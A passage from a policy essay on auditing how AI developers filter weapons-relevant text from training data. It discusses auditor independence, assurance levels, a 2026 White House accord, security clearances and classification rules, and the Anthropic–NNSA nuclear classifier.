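Fear of lawsuits could shrink the pool further. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they assess, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may reasonably turn down the highest-risk work, where an outside check would be most valuable. They propose a "safe harbor" that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow agreed practice. They would keep it narrow so that someone is still liable if harm occurs.

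Money for the reading itself is unlikely to be the obstacle. At $300 an hour, 500 hours cost $150,000.

### When the reviewer helped write the test

Few people know this subject, and the same names recur. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, built their filter on papers that the WMDP consortium had assembled. The UK AI Security Institute took part in *Deep Ignorance*, supplied text for OpenMined's trial search of a corpus, and tests developers' models before release. Stephen Casper co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance* and Brundage and colleagues' proposal for auditing. These overlaps are not improper, and they are hard to avoid in a young field.

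A conflict of interest arises when one of these groups audits a filter based on its own work. Suppose a developer built its blocklist from WMDP's papers and then hired members of the consortium to check it. They would be excellent at confirming that the developer had removed what they once selected, but poorly placed to notice a subject they had left out, and they might be embarrassed to report one. Owning no shares in the developer would not remove this conflict, because it is with their own earlier judgement.

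Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that evaluators relied on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Contracts were usually confidential and negotiated case by case, and some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. Evaluators who publish unwelcome findings may therefore not be hired again.

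According to Anderljung and colleagues, independent scrutiny requires a developer to give up some control over who selects and pays the reviewers, what questions and methods they use, what they may see, and what happens to their findings. In an audit of filtering, the questions and methods include how hazardous text is defined. A developer that picks a lenient definition can give up control over the other decisions at little risk to itself. Access includes how the sample is drawn, and the rule of three holds only if the auditor, not the developer, picks the documents at random from the whole retained set.

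They also call for a "searching attitude", meaning that reviewers should have an active incentive to find faults. Someone paid by the hour to read 30,000 mostly harmless pages has very little incentive to do so. Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several teams work on the same system and rewarding those that expose flaws. A reward for each missed document would give reviewers a reason to read closely, but it would also tempt them to flag borderline text, so someone without a stake in the reward would have to judge what they find.

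Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their safeguards from financial auditing:

- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses any they have.
- People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.
- Audit firms keep their audits strictly apart from consulting.
- No audit firm depends on a single client for a material part of its revenue.

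The revenue rule is difficult to meet with so few clients. Other industries often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm that audited only six developers and earned the same from each would get 16.7% of its fees from each one, above both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms take on other business. A large accounting firm already has plenty of other business, but a biosecurity consultancy with a dozen staff, which has the virologists these audits need, may not.

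They make a similar concession on staff. Where a long cooling-off period would rule out too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. That seems a fair compromise for most of an audit. It is harder to accept here, because the whole conclusion depends on recognising the hazardous documents, which is the kind of narrow technical task a recent employee could be given.

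Paying auditors from a source other than the audited company would remove one pressure on them. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent, expert reviewer can judge only what the developer provides. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has verified directly and how much the auditor has accepted on the company's word. Their cost and readiness figures are rough estimates from January 2026.

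| Level | Duration | Access to training data | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | None; staff attest to how they trained the model | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Subsets | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The data, with records that tie it to the training run | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
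| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The data, with tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, nobody outside the company reads any training documents. An auditor can test the finished model for dangerous knowledge but has only the developer's statement about the filtering. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers.

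Auditors can first read the training data at AAL-2, the scheme's near-term goal for the most advanced companies. But at this level they assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A developer could give them a subset of its corpus that it had cleaned with special care, and 500 hours of expert reading would then support a claim about that subset only. To claim anything about the model, auditors also need proof that the company trained it on the corpus they are auditing, which the scheme introduces at AAL-3.

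An auditor could therefore be highly expert at reading the data and still deliver only moderate assurance. A team could also have perfect records of a corpus that none of its members is able to judge. The scheme was also designed with closed models in mind, and Brundage and colleagues say only part of it applies to open-weight models, for which the case for filtering is strongest.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends, but less reason to doubt its description of how little takes place.

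### The White House accord

Demand for auditors is about to rise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks on developers. The company puts internal controls on its models, including for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and a board committee oversees everyone involved.

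The accord is voluntary, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. He also reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The administration is considering whether to turn the accord into law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

The companies were given deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX now appeared on the list in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for a board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI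 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check against. Four weeks from the meeting is also very little time to find a firm and negotiate access, let alone recruit a chemist and a virologist without ties to any of the six companies. A developer in a hurry will probably turn to an evaluator it already works with.

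Neither Mascellino nor Open Magazine mentions training data in describing the accord. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", which suggests that they cover the model rather than its training data. A company could count its data filter as one of the biosecurity controls, and the auditor could then examine it, but neither account mentions a requirement for either of them to do so.

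Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of their work, with formal accreditation "where appropriate". In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor also calls for rules and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

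Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance, and entry requirements tend to favour firms that already meet them. But the gap both describe is real, and Brundage and colleagues called for accreditation eight months before the accord existed. They proposed a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist endorsements on top, and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's credentials. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

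Ordinary accreditation would do little to prepare reviewers to read hazardous text. Desai describes two kinds of expertise: technical evaluators understand how models behave, and assurance professionals understand governance and evidence. Neither kind would have helped Ana and Ben. Brundage and colleagues list biosecurity and cybersecurity, but not chemistry, among their possible endorsements.

A biosecurity endorsement would also need an exam. The obvious format is to have candidates grade a set of documents, with an answer key agreed by subject experts. A university could probably set the exam if it used proxy text. If the exam had to show that candidates can recognise real hazardous text, both examiners and candidates would need access to examples of it.

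## Does the reviewer need a security clearance?

Governments require experts to hold a security clearance before they read secret material about weapons. A clearance is a government's decision that a named person may receive classified information up to a stated level. An auditor who reads weapons-relevant text for an AI developer might be asked to hold one for three reasons: some of the text may be classified, the list or test for judging the text may be a government secret, or the developer may want proof that it can trust a stranger with its removed set.

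A reviewer of text gathered from the public web clearly needs a clearance only if the standard for judging that text is secret. Classified documents probably turn up in web data occasionally, but that hardly justifies clearing everyone who reads a sample. A clearance is also a poor test of trustworthiness, because it is slow to get and the background check covers the wrong things.

### How an American clearance works

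People in the United States cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a particular job that requires one, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide for government contractors. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then check the applicant's background. Finally, officials weigh the findings and decide whether the person is eligible, a stage called adjudication.

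The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs what the person may then see and sets three levels of secrecy. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave".

To see a classified file, a reviewer who is eligible for access must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that a specific task requires the information. A virologist cleared to Top Secret for work on disease surveillance would have no right to see a classified list of weapons topics until someone gave them a task that depended on it.

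The building and the computers have to qualify too. Nobody may take classified material off official premises without authorisation, and the systems that hold it must keep unauthorised people out. A firm that wants to work on such material in its own offices therefore needs a cleared facility, which is expensive for a biosecurity consultancy with a dozen staff. Small contractors and universities have a cheaper option, which is to do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems. A speaker described such a service at a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security.

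### How long it takes

Published clearance times depend heavily on which cases and stages officials count. The most recent government-wide figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee federal vetting. The trade site ClearanceJobs has reported DCSA's separate figures for defence contractors, whose position is closest to a private auditor's.

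| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | about 85 days | about 148 days |
| Investigation only, all DCSA cases, April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, defence contractors, average of all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Government target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

(The council's own categories are "moderate risk" and "high risk", which are a little broader than the two clearance levels.)

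For contractors seeking Top Secret clearance, the 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and then 126 for adjudication, the longest stage.

If a developer hired an auditor on 3 December 2026, when the companies in the White House accord accepted their deadlines, and a new Top Secret clearance took the average time, the auditor would be cleared on 3 August 2027. That eight-month wait is well over twice the three months it takes to read a sample of 30,000 documents.

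These figures are less certain than they look. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. The Performance Accountability Council's publications also give different times for the fastest 90% of investigations between April and June. The main report gives 49 days for moderate-risk cases and 67 for high-risk ones, while the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 40 and 60.

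The council estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting start their jobs early on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies sent in data. Starting early does not by itself entitle anyone to read classified files. Hiring someone who already holds a clearance is much quicker. DCSA reports that moving a vetted person between organisations within the Department of War takes up to two days. A client in a hurry would therefore look first among people who already work for the government or its contractors, which narrows the choice of auditors even before the client considers expertise in virology.

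### How British vetting works

In the UK, too, the job determines whether someone needs vetting. The government department responsible for a post makes that decision, according to the UK government's *National security vetting*, and a sponsor opens the case. The sponsor also verifies the applicant's identity, employment history and, where applicable, right to work in the UK, according to *How to use the NSVS Portal as a Sponsor*, published by United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the government body that carries out the checks.

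Two clearance levels matter most for an auditor. One is Security Check (SC), which is for people who need long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material, or occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET material. For SC, UKSV examines criminal records, credit history, the employer's records and the files of the Security Service (MI5). It interviews the applicant only in exceptional cases.

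Developed Vetting (DV) is for frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a full review of the person's finances, a detailed interview and conversations with referees. A DV clearance comes up for formal review after seven years. An SC clearance lasts ten, or seven for contractors whose firms have no facility clearance.

The UK does not publish average vetting times. The NAO's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, a 2023 report from Britain's public spending watchdog, found that UKSV was missing its targets of completing 85% of SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. Jarvis (2025), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that the service had recovered and was meeting all its targets. When an MP asked for the actual averages, he gave none and wrote in *Vetting* (2025) that the government does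 not otherwise comment on security matters. If the old targets still apply, British vetting is considerably faster than the American process for contractors, but nobody outside the government can verify this.

The department that employs the person, rather than UKSV, has the final say. Jarvis (2026) explained in *Public Appointments* that UKSV provides a service, while the department remains accountable for the appointment and for managing the risk. On 20 April 2026 the prime minister ordered a rapid review of the whole DV process, including cases where departments may have overridden UKSV's advice. A private audit has no department to take responsibility for that risk unless the government commissions the work.

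### Is the text itself classified?

Weapons-relevant training data is usually not classified. Under a 2009 executive order, an official may classify information only if it meets four conditions. The official must have the authority to classify it. The information must fall under one of eight listed subjects, which include the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Finally, the US government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government.

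Most web text, however dangerous, does not meet the ownership condition. The government does not own a university's paper on virus engineering, a stranger's forum post or a security firm's account of a software flaw. The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Such text is unclassified, so a private auditor needs no clearance to read it.

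Leaked documents are an exception. Under the order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so a secret report posted online is still secret when a developer's software copies it into a corpus. The number of such documents in a typical corpus is unknown. If there were 1,000 in a retained set of 375 million documents, an auditor who read 30,000 at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one. If all 1,000 concerned weapons and the filter caught every one, they would instead be in a removed set of about 34.5 million documents, and an auditor who read 30,000 of those at random would have a 58% chance.

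Giving the auditor a clearance would not solve this problem. Clearance holders have no right to read the document without a need to know, and they may have more to lose than other people by opening it. When WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office told federal employees and contractors not to view them on unclassified computers without authorisation. A cleared reviewer working on a developer's ordinary computers could face the same difficulty. A more useful step would be to agree beforehand on what a reviewer does on seeing a classification marking, such as closing the document, recording its identifier and telling a named lawyer.

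### When a pile of public documents becomes secret

The removed papers might be classifiable as a set even if each one is unclassified. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and that no item reveals on its own. A filter's output arguably reveals such a relationship by showing which papers matter, and an expert's ranked list of the most dangerous ones does so even more clearly.

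A compilation must still meet the ordinary conditions for classification, however, including ownership. If a private developer sorts public documents for its own purposes, the order gives officials no obvious way to classify the collection, because the government neither produced nor commissioned it. But if a federal agency hires an auditor to find missed documents, the auditor's list is weapons information produced for the government, and its disclosure could plausibly do harm. An official could therefore classify the list even though every document on it is available online.

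Under the order, a contractor or grant holder who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If the agency classifies a list of missed documents written by an uncleared professor under a federal contract, the professor could lose the right to read it.

So the same reading of the same corpus may need no clearance when a company pays for it and a Secret clearance when the government does. That is a reason for a government to settle the status of the findings before it commissions an audit. (It is also a reason for some auditors to prefer private clients, which is awkward if government experts are the ones who know most about weapons.)

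### Nuclear text is different

Information about nuclear weapons falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the 1946 act and kept it, with a revised definition, in the 1954 act, which is still in force. Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government does not have to own the information for the definition to apply. The US government has taken it to cover even what private people work out for themselves, which is why critics call such information "born secret".

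The government relied on this reading in 1979 to persuade a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Biology, chemistry and computer security have no equivalent of Restricted Data. But a single filter may well cover nuclear weapons along with biology and chemistry, as Chen and colleagues' did. An auditor could sensibly give the nuclear documents to a reviewer with an Energy Department clearance and let uncleared virologists and chemists read the rest.

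### When the standard is secret

A reviewer will need a clearance if the government classifies the standard for the audit. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. That process applies to finished models rather than training data. If an agency drew up a similarly classified list of topics to filter out of training data, an uncleared auditor could read every document in the corpus and still be unable to tell which ones the filters should have removed.

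### Does a clearance show that a reviewer can be trusted?

A developer might want its reviewer to hold a clearance even where everything is unclassified, because the data it removed could help an attacker. The developer cannot search criminal records or intelligence files itself, but a government has already done so for anyone who holds a clearance. The United States also monitors clearance holders in a way that no private reference comes close to matching. It has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with "continuous vetting", in which automated checks of records alert officials when something changes.

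But American and British investigators look for debts, crimes, lies and foreign ties, and don't test whether the applicant can tell a dangerous protocol from a harmless one. Someone could pass Developed Vetting without knowing any biology. The checks don't always screen out untrustworthy people either, since some insiders have passed them and gone on to commit serious crimes. When Ana and Ben disagreed over the vaccine handout, knowing whether either held a clearance would not have helped the developer work out which of them had graded it correctly.

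A clearance also gives weaker protection here than in government. The threat of prosecution or dismissal helps restrain cleared people from disclosing classified information. A removed set made of public documents is not classified, so if a cleared auditor passed it to a friend, the penalties for mishandling classified information would not apply, though the developer could probably sue for breach of contract.

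An American security clearance requires a sponsor and a job that involves classified information, and a private audit of unclassified text provides neither. A developer that insisted on clearances would therefore have to choose among people who had obtained clearances for other work.

Requiring a clearance would exclude many of the best candidates. The United States grants clearances only to its citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners who have skills the government cannot find elsewhere. Even among citizens, many academic virologists have never had a reason to seek one. Several UK-based researchers helped build the filter described in *Deep Ignorance*, but an American clearance requirement would probably have kept them from auditing a similar one.

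Requiring a clearance could also compromise the auditor's independence. The government can withdraw a clearance, and many contractors would lose their livelihood if it did. Some nondisclosure agreements also require the person to submit writing for official review before publishing it. This matters little if the audit concerns only the developer, but it gives an agency some power over an auditor who wants to say that the agency's own list of hazards is badly incomplete. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditors who depend on a single client for revenue. An auditor who depends on one government for permission to work has a similar problem, and taking on more clients would not fix it.

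### Two schemes that fit better

Governments already run schemes that come closer to what an audit needs. One is the FBI's security risk assessment for people who handle "select agents and toxins", the pathogens and poisons that US health and agriculture officials have listed as dangerous. Congress created the assessment after the anthrax letters of 2001. A laboratory registers with the government and names each person who will have access, and the FBI checks them against a fixed list of disqualifications. These include serious criminal charges or convictions, unlawful drug use, and suspected links to terrorism or to a foreign power's intelligence work. Approval lasts up to three years.

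The assessment is attractive because it is much narrower than a clearance. It checks for specific reasons to keep a person away from pathogens and does not try to judge their whole character. Most foreign scientists can pass, but the law bars people who are in the country unlawfully. It also bars nationals of states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. The laboratory is responsible for judging skill and must ensure that everyone with access has suitable education, training or experience.

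The law covers people with access to the organisms and toxins themselves, so an auditor who only wants to read documents cannot apply for the check. Congress would have to extend the scheme to cover such auditors, or the government would have to offer the same check to volunteers.

The other scheme is CHECK, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs for penetration testers, who attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The centre approves companies to test government systems and other important networks. Their testers generally need SC clearance and must also prove their ability, typically in a practical exam, with a harder standard for team leaders. CHECK is the clearest example of a government requiring both trustworthiness and tested skill from private reviewers.

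CHECK testers need SC because they work inside government systems where they may come across sensitive official information. An auditor of web text does not have that need, so CHECK is not evidence that outside reviewers need clearances in general. The CHECK exam also does not cover the right skill for most of the audit work. A CHECK team leader might be very good at judging whether a piece of exploit code would still work, but nobody runs a comparable exam for recognising hazardous virology.

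| Scheme | What it looks for | Tests of skill | Foreign nationals | What it gives access to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance | Loyalty, reliability, exposure to pressure | None | Rarely eligible | Classified information, with a need to know |
| UK SC and DV | Much the same; DV goes deeper into finances and personal life | None | Sometimes eligible, usually after some years of UK residence | SECRET and TOP SECRET material |
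| FBI risk assessment | A fixed list of disqualifications | None by the FBI; the laboratory ensures competence | Mostly eligible | Listed pathogens and toxins |
| CHECK | SC vetting | Exams, with a higher standard for leaders | As for SC | Government and other important computer systems |

A sensible scheme for auditors would probably combine the FBI's short list of disqualifications with CHECK's exam. Nobody has built such a scheme. It would need an exam for each subject and a body willing to run the background checks, which would have to be open to foreign experts or the pool of auditors would shrink again.

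### Can nationality keep out a government's own evaluators?

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which had usually tested leading American models before their release, lost early access to at least one of them. For a foreign expert, working for an allied government counted for no more in that case than a private certificate.

On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed the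 report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations.

It is less clear what happened to the models that the two companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But the article relies on Politico's sources, and neither company had responded when it was published.

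A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The first was that "they're American companies", and the official added that the administration had treated every new frontier model the same way. The second was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the request came amid official concern about the cyber risks of more capable models. If a new model can find weaknesses in software, the country that sees it first has time to repair its own software.

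Neither of these reasons has to do with whether the institute's staff are trustworthy or competent. Every one of them could have held DV clearance and the request would have been the same. And although the request was about who should go first, nationality can also be an outright bar. Stan notes a Bloomberg report that the US government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. (Export rules can have a similar effect on documents.)

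The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the request, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

All of this concerned access to models. The security argument is weaker for a training corpus, because most of the text is already on the web, where Britain can read it. The argument might still apply to some of the documents removed from the corpus, such as write-ups of flaws that American agencies have not yet fixed. The ownership argument doesn't depend on the data being dangerous, and a White House that accepted it for models could make the same request about an American company's training data. A developer that relies on a British evaluator for its audit would therefore be wise to have an American one who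 could take over.

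## How can an audit work when the standard is itself classified?

An auditor with the right nationality and clearance can read a secret standard but may be unable to tell the developer what is in it. Suppose a cleared physicist sampling a retained set finds an old conference paper with one paragraph the US government still considers secret. The paper has been on a university website for years. If the physicist asks the developer to delete it, an uncleared engineer will probably open the file to see what was wrong, and will then know where a secret is and that the government thinks it is real. If the physicist keeps quiet, the next model may learn the paragraph.

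Giving the engineer a security clearance would only partly help. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that most staff at AI companies have no clearance. A cleared engineer would also have to delete the file without telling colleagues why, even though they could see the deletion in the logs.

### Why pointing at a document can confirm a secret

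The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons secrets, has a "no comment" policy that bars cleared staff and contractors from commenting on classified information that appears in public. Its *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would help an uncleared person locate the information, or confirm that it is secret or technically accurate. The current regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, binds anyone with access to secret nuclear information and also covers information they suspect is classified.

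Public writing about nuclear weapons can still need protection because it mixes true statements with mistakes and guesses, and an outsider can't easily tell which is which. A cleared expert's remark would help to sort them. Even saying that a claim is wrong helps, because it rules out one possibility. Silence can help too, since someone who discusses nine reports freely and answers "no comment" about the tenth has identified the tenth as the sensitive one. The bulletin therefore suggests giving the same refusal to every question on a sensitive subject, such as the stockpile's location.

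The rules on collections matter most for an audit. Cleared staff may collect unmarked public documents on a general subject such as nuclear weapons, but they may not limit the collection to documents that contain classified information or annotate a document to show that it does. If the standard were the department's own list of secrets, these rules would forbid an auditor from compiling a list of missed documents or putting a grade beside each title.

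The developer's deletions could reveal the same list. Some developers of open models publish their training corpora. If a government-supplied filter removed only the documents containing secrets, anyone could identify those documents by comparing the published corpus with the web crawl it came from. The department has noticed a smaller version of this problem and told staff that wiping a computer after someone has merely read a leaked file "may be counterproductive by drawing attention to the document".

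The policy has exceptions. Officials may give the result of a classification review to whoever submitted the document, so a developer that already suspected a particular file could perhaps ask about it, though reviewers would probably not want to check 34 million web pages. The department can also discuss such documents officially when safety or public health requires it. For written reports, the regulation recommends moving the classified parts into an addendum so that the rest can be public. An audit report could follow that model, but the developer would receive only the public part, which would lack the details it needs.

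An uncleared physicist who has never had access to nuclear secrets is not bound by the "no comment" rule and could flag the same conference paper because it discusses weapons in detail. The flag would not confirm that the paper contains classified information. An audit team might therefore let uncleared reviewers name documents and assign cleared reviewers only to work that never singles out a document.

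### A classifier built from secret knowledge

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, have already used classified expertise to build a tool that people without clearances can use. They began by testing Claude in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed no one had done before with a frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024.

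After about a year of these tests, Anthropic and the NNSA began work on a classifier, which they announced in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA wrote a list of "nuclear risk indicators" to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level let the NNSA share its contents with Anthropic's team, who used them to build the classifier.

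Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier without showing each other their best evidence, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. The team made changes based on the agency's comments and repeated the cycle.

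In this test the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the share of harmful prompts,

0.052 × h = 0.038, and h ≈ 0.73.

About 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were benign, and none of them raised a false alarm. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the rule of three, zero errors in 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3/80, or nearly 4%.

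Real conversations were harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

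### From conversations to documents

The NNSA classifier screens what people type to a chatbot, and nobody appears to have used it on a training corpus. The shareable list of indicators is the step most worth copying, but an agency would have to rewrite it for documents. The new indicators would have to depend more on content and level of detail, because a textbook chapter that could serve either a student or a weapons builder lacks the clues to intent that a conversation often gives.

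Artificial examples would also work for documents, with the added advantage that an official who labels an invented document "hazardous" doesn't identify a real one. The official would still have to grade the subject and level of detail without confirming whether any technical claim in the text is correct.

But Chen and colleagues found that a classifier that does well on artificial documents can fail on real ones, so someone has to test the finished filter on real documents too. Privacy concerns stopped Anthropic from sharing conversations, but they are much smaller here because most of a corpus comes from the public web. A developer could send a copy of its retained set to a secure government facility, much as Anthropic did with its model, and cleared reviewers could search it there.

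False alarms cost less in a corpus than in a chat service. A wrongly flagged user may lose a legitimate answer, but a wrongly flagged document is one of hundreds of millions. Misses are worse, because the same fact may appear in many documents and the filter has to catch all of them. If a fact appeared in 20 documents and the filter caught each with probability 0.948, independently, the chance of catching all 20 would be 0.948²⁰, or about 34%. (Copies of the same page would probably pass or fail together, so the real figure would depend on how varied the documents were.)

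### Executive Order 14409

The most prominent US attempt to apply a classified standard to commercial AI is the test of models' cyber capabilities that President Trump ordered in June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop the test and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn the reasons for the decision.

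The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline. But on 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which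 models it covers. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of government records but revealed the framework only "very partly".

The order does not direct anyone to inspect a training corpus, and its classified process excludes biology and chemistry. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) raises the possibility that participating companies could face more probing questions about their training data, which may be the closest the order comes to an audit of filtering. The framework is still the best available guide to how the US government might run a classified standard for filtering.

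### Should the standard stay secret?

There are good reasons to keep the standard secret. A published test of dangerous hacking skills would have to describe them, and might reveal which unfixed software weaknesses the NSA knows about. A published list of weapons topics to filter would be worse, since it would point attackers to the most useful subjects. Secrecy also makes the test harder to cheat, because a developer that knew which documents the auditor would look for could remove only those and leave similar ones in the training data.

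De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should be classified but argues that the threshold for review need not be. For decades, the US government has published export-control limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, choose from a fixed set of outcomes, and give written reasons with only narrow redactions.

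A filtering standard could work similarly, with public subjects and grades but secret test documents. This would suit most of chemistry and cyber, but it would fail wherever naming a subject is itself hazardous. Private researchers have met that problem too. Li and colleagues left some areas of biology out of their public test, and Marshall and colleagues would not name one of their themes.

Secrecy also favours the companies that are allowed to see the rules. In September 2026 more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had previewed the text to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Sharing a filtering standard this selectively would do more damage, because developers of open-weight models have the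 most reason to filter well.

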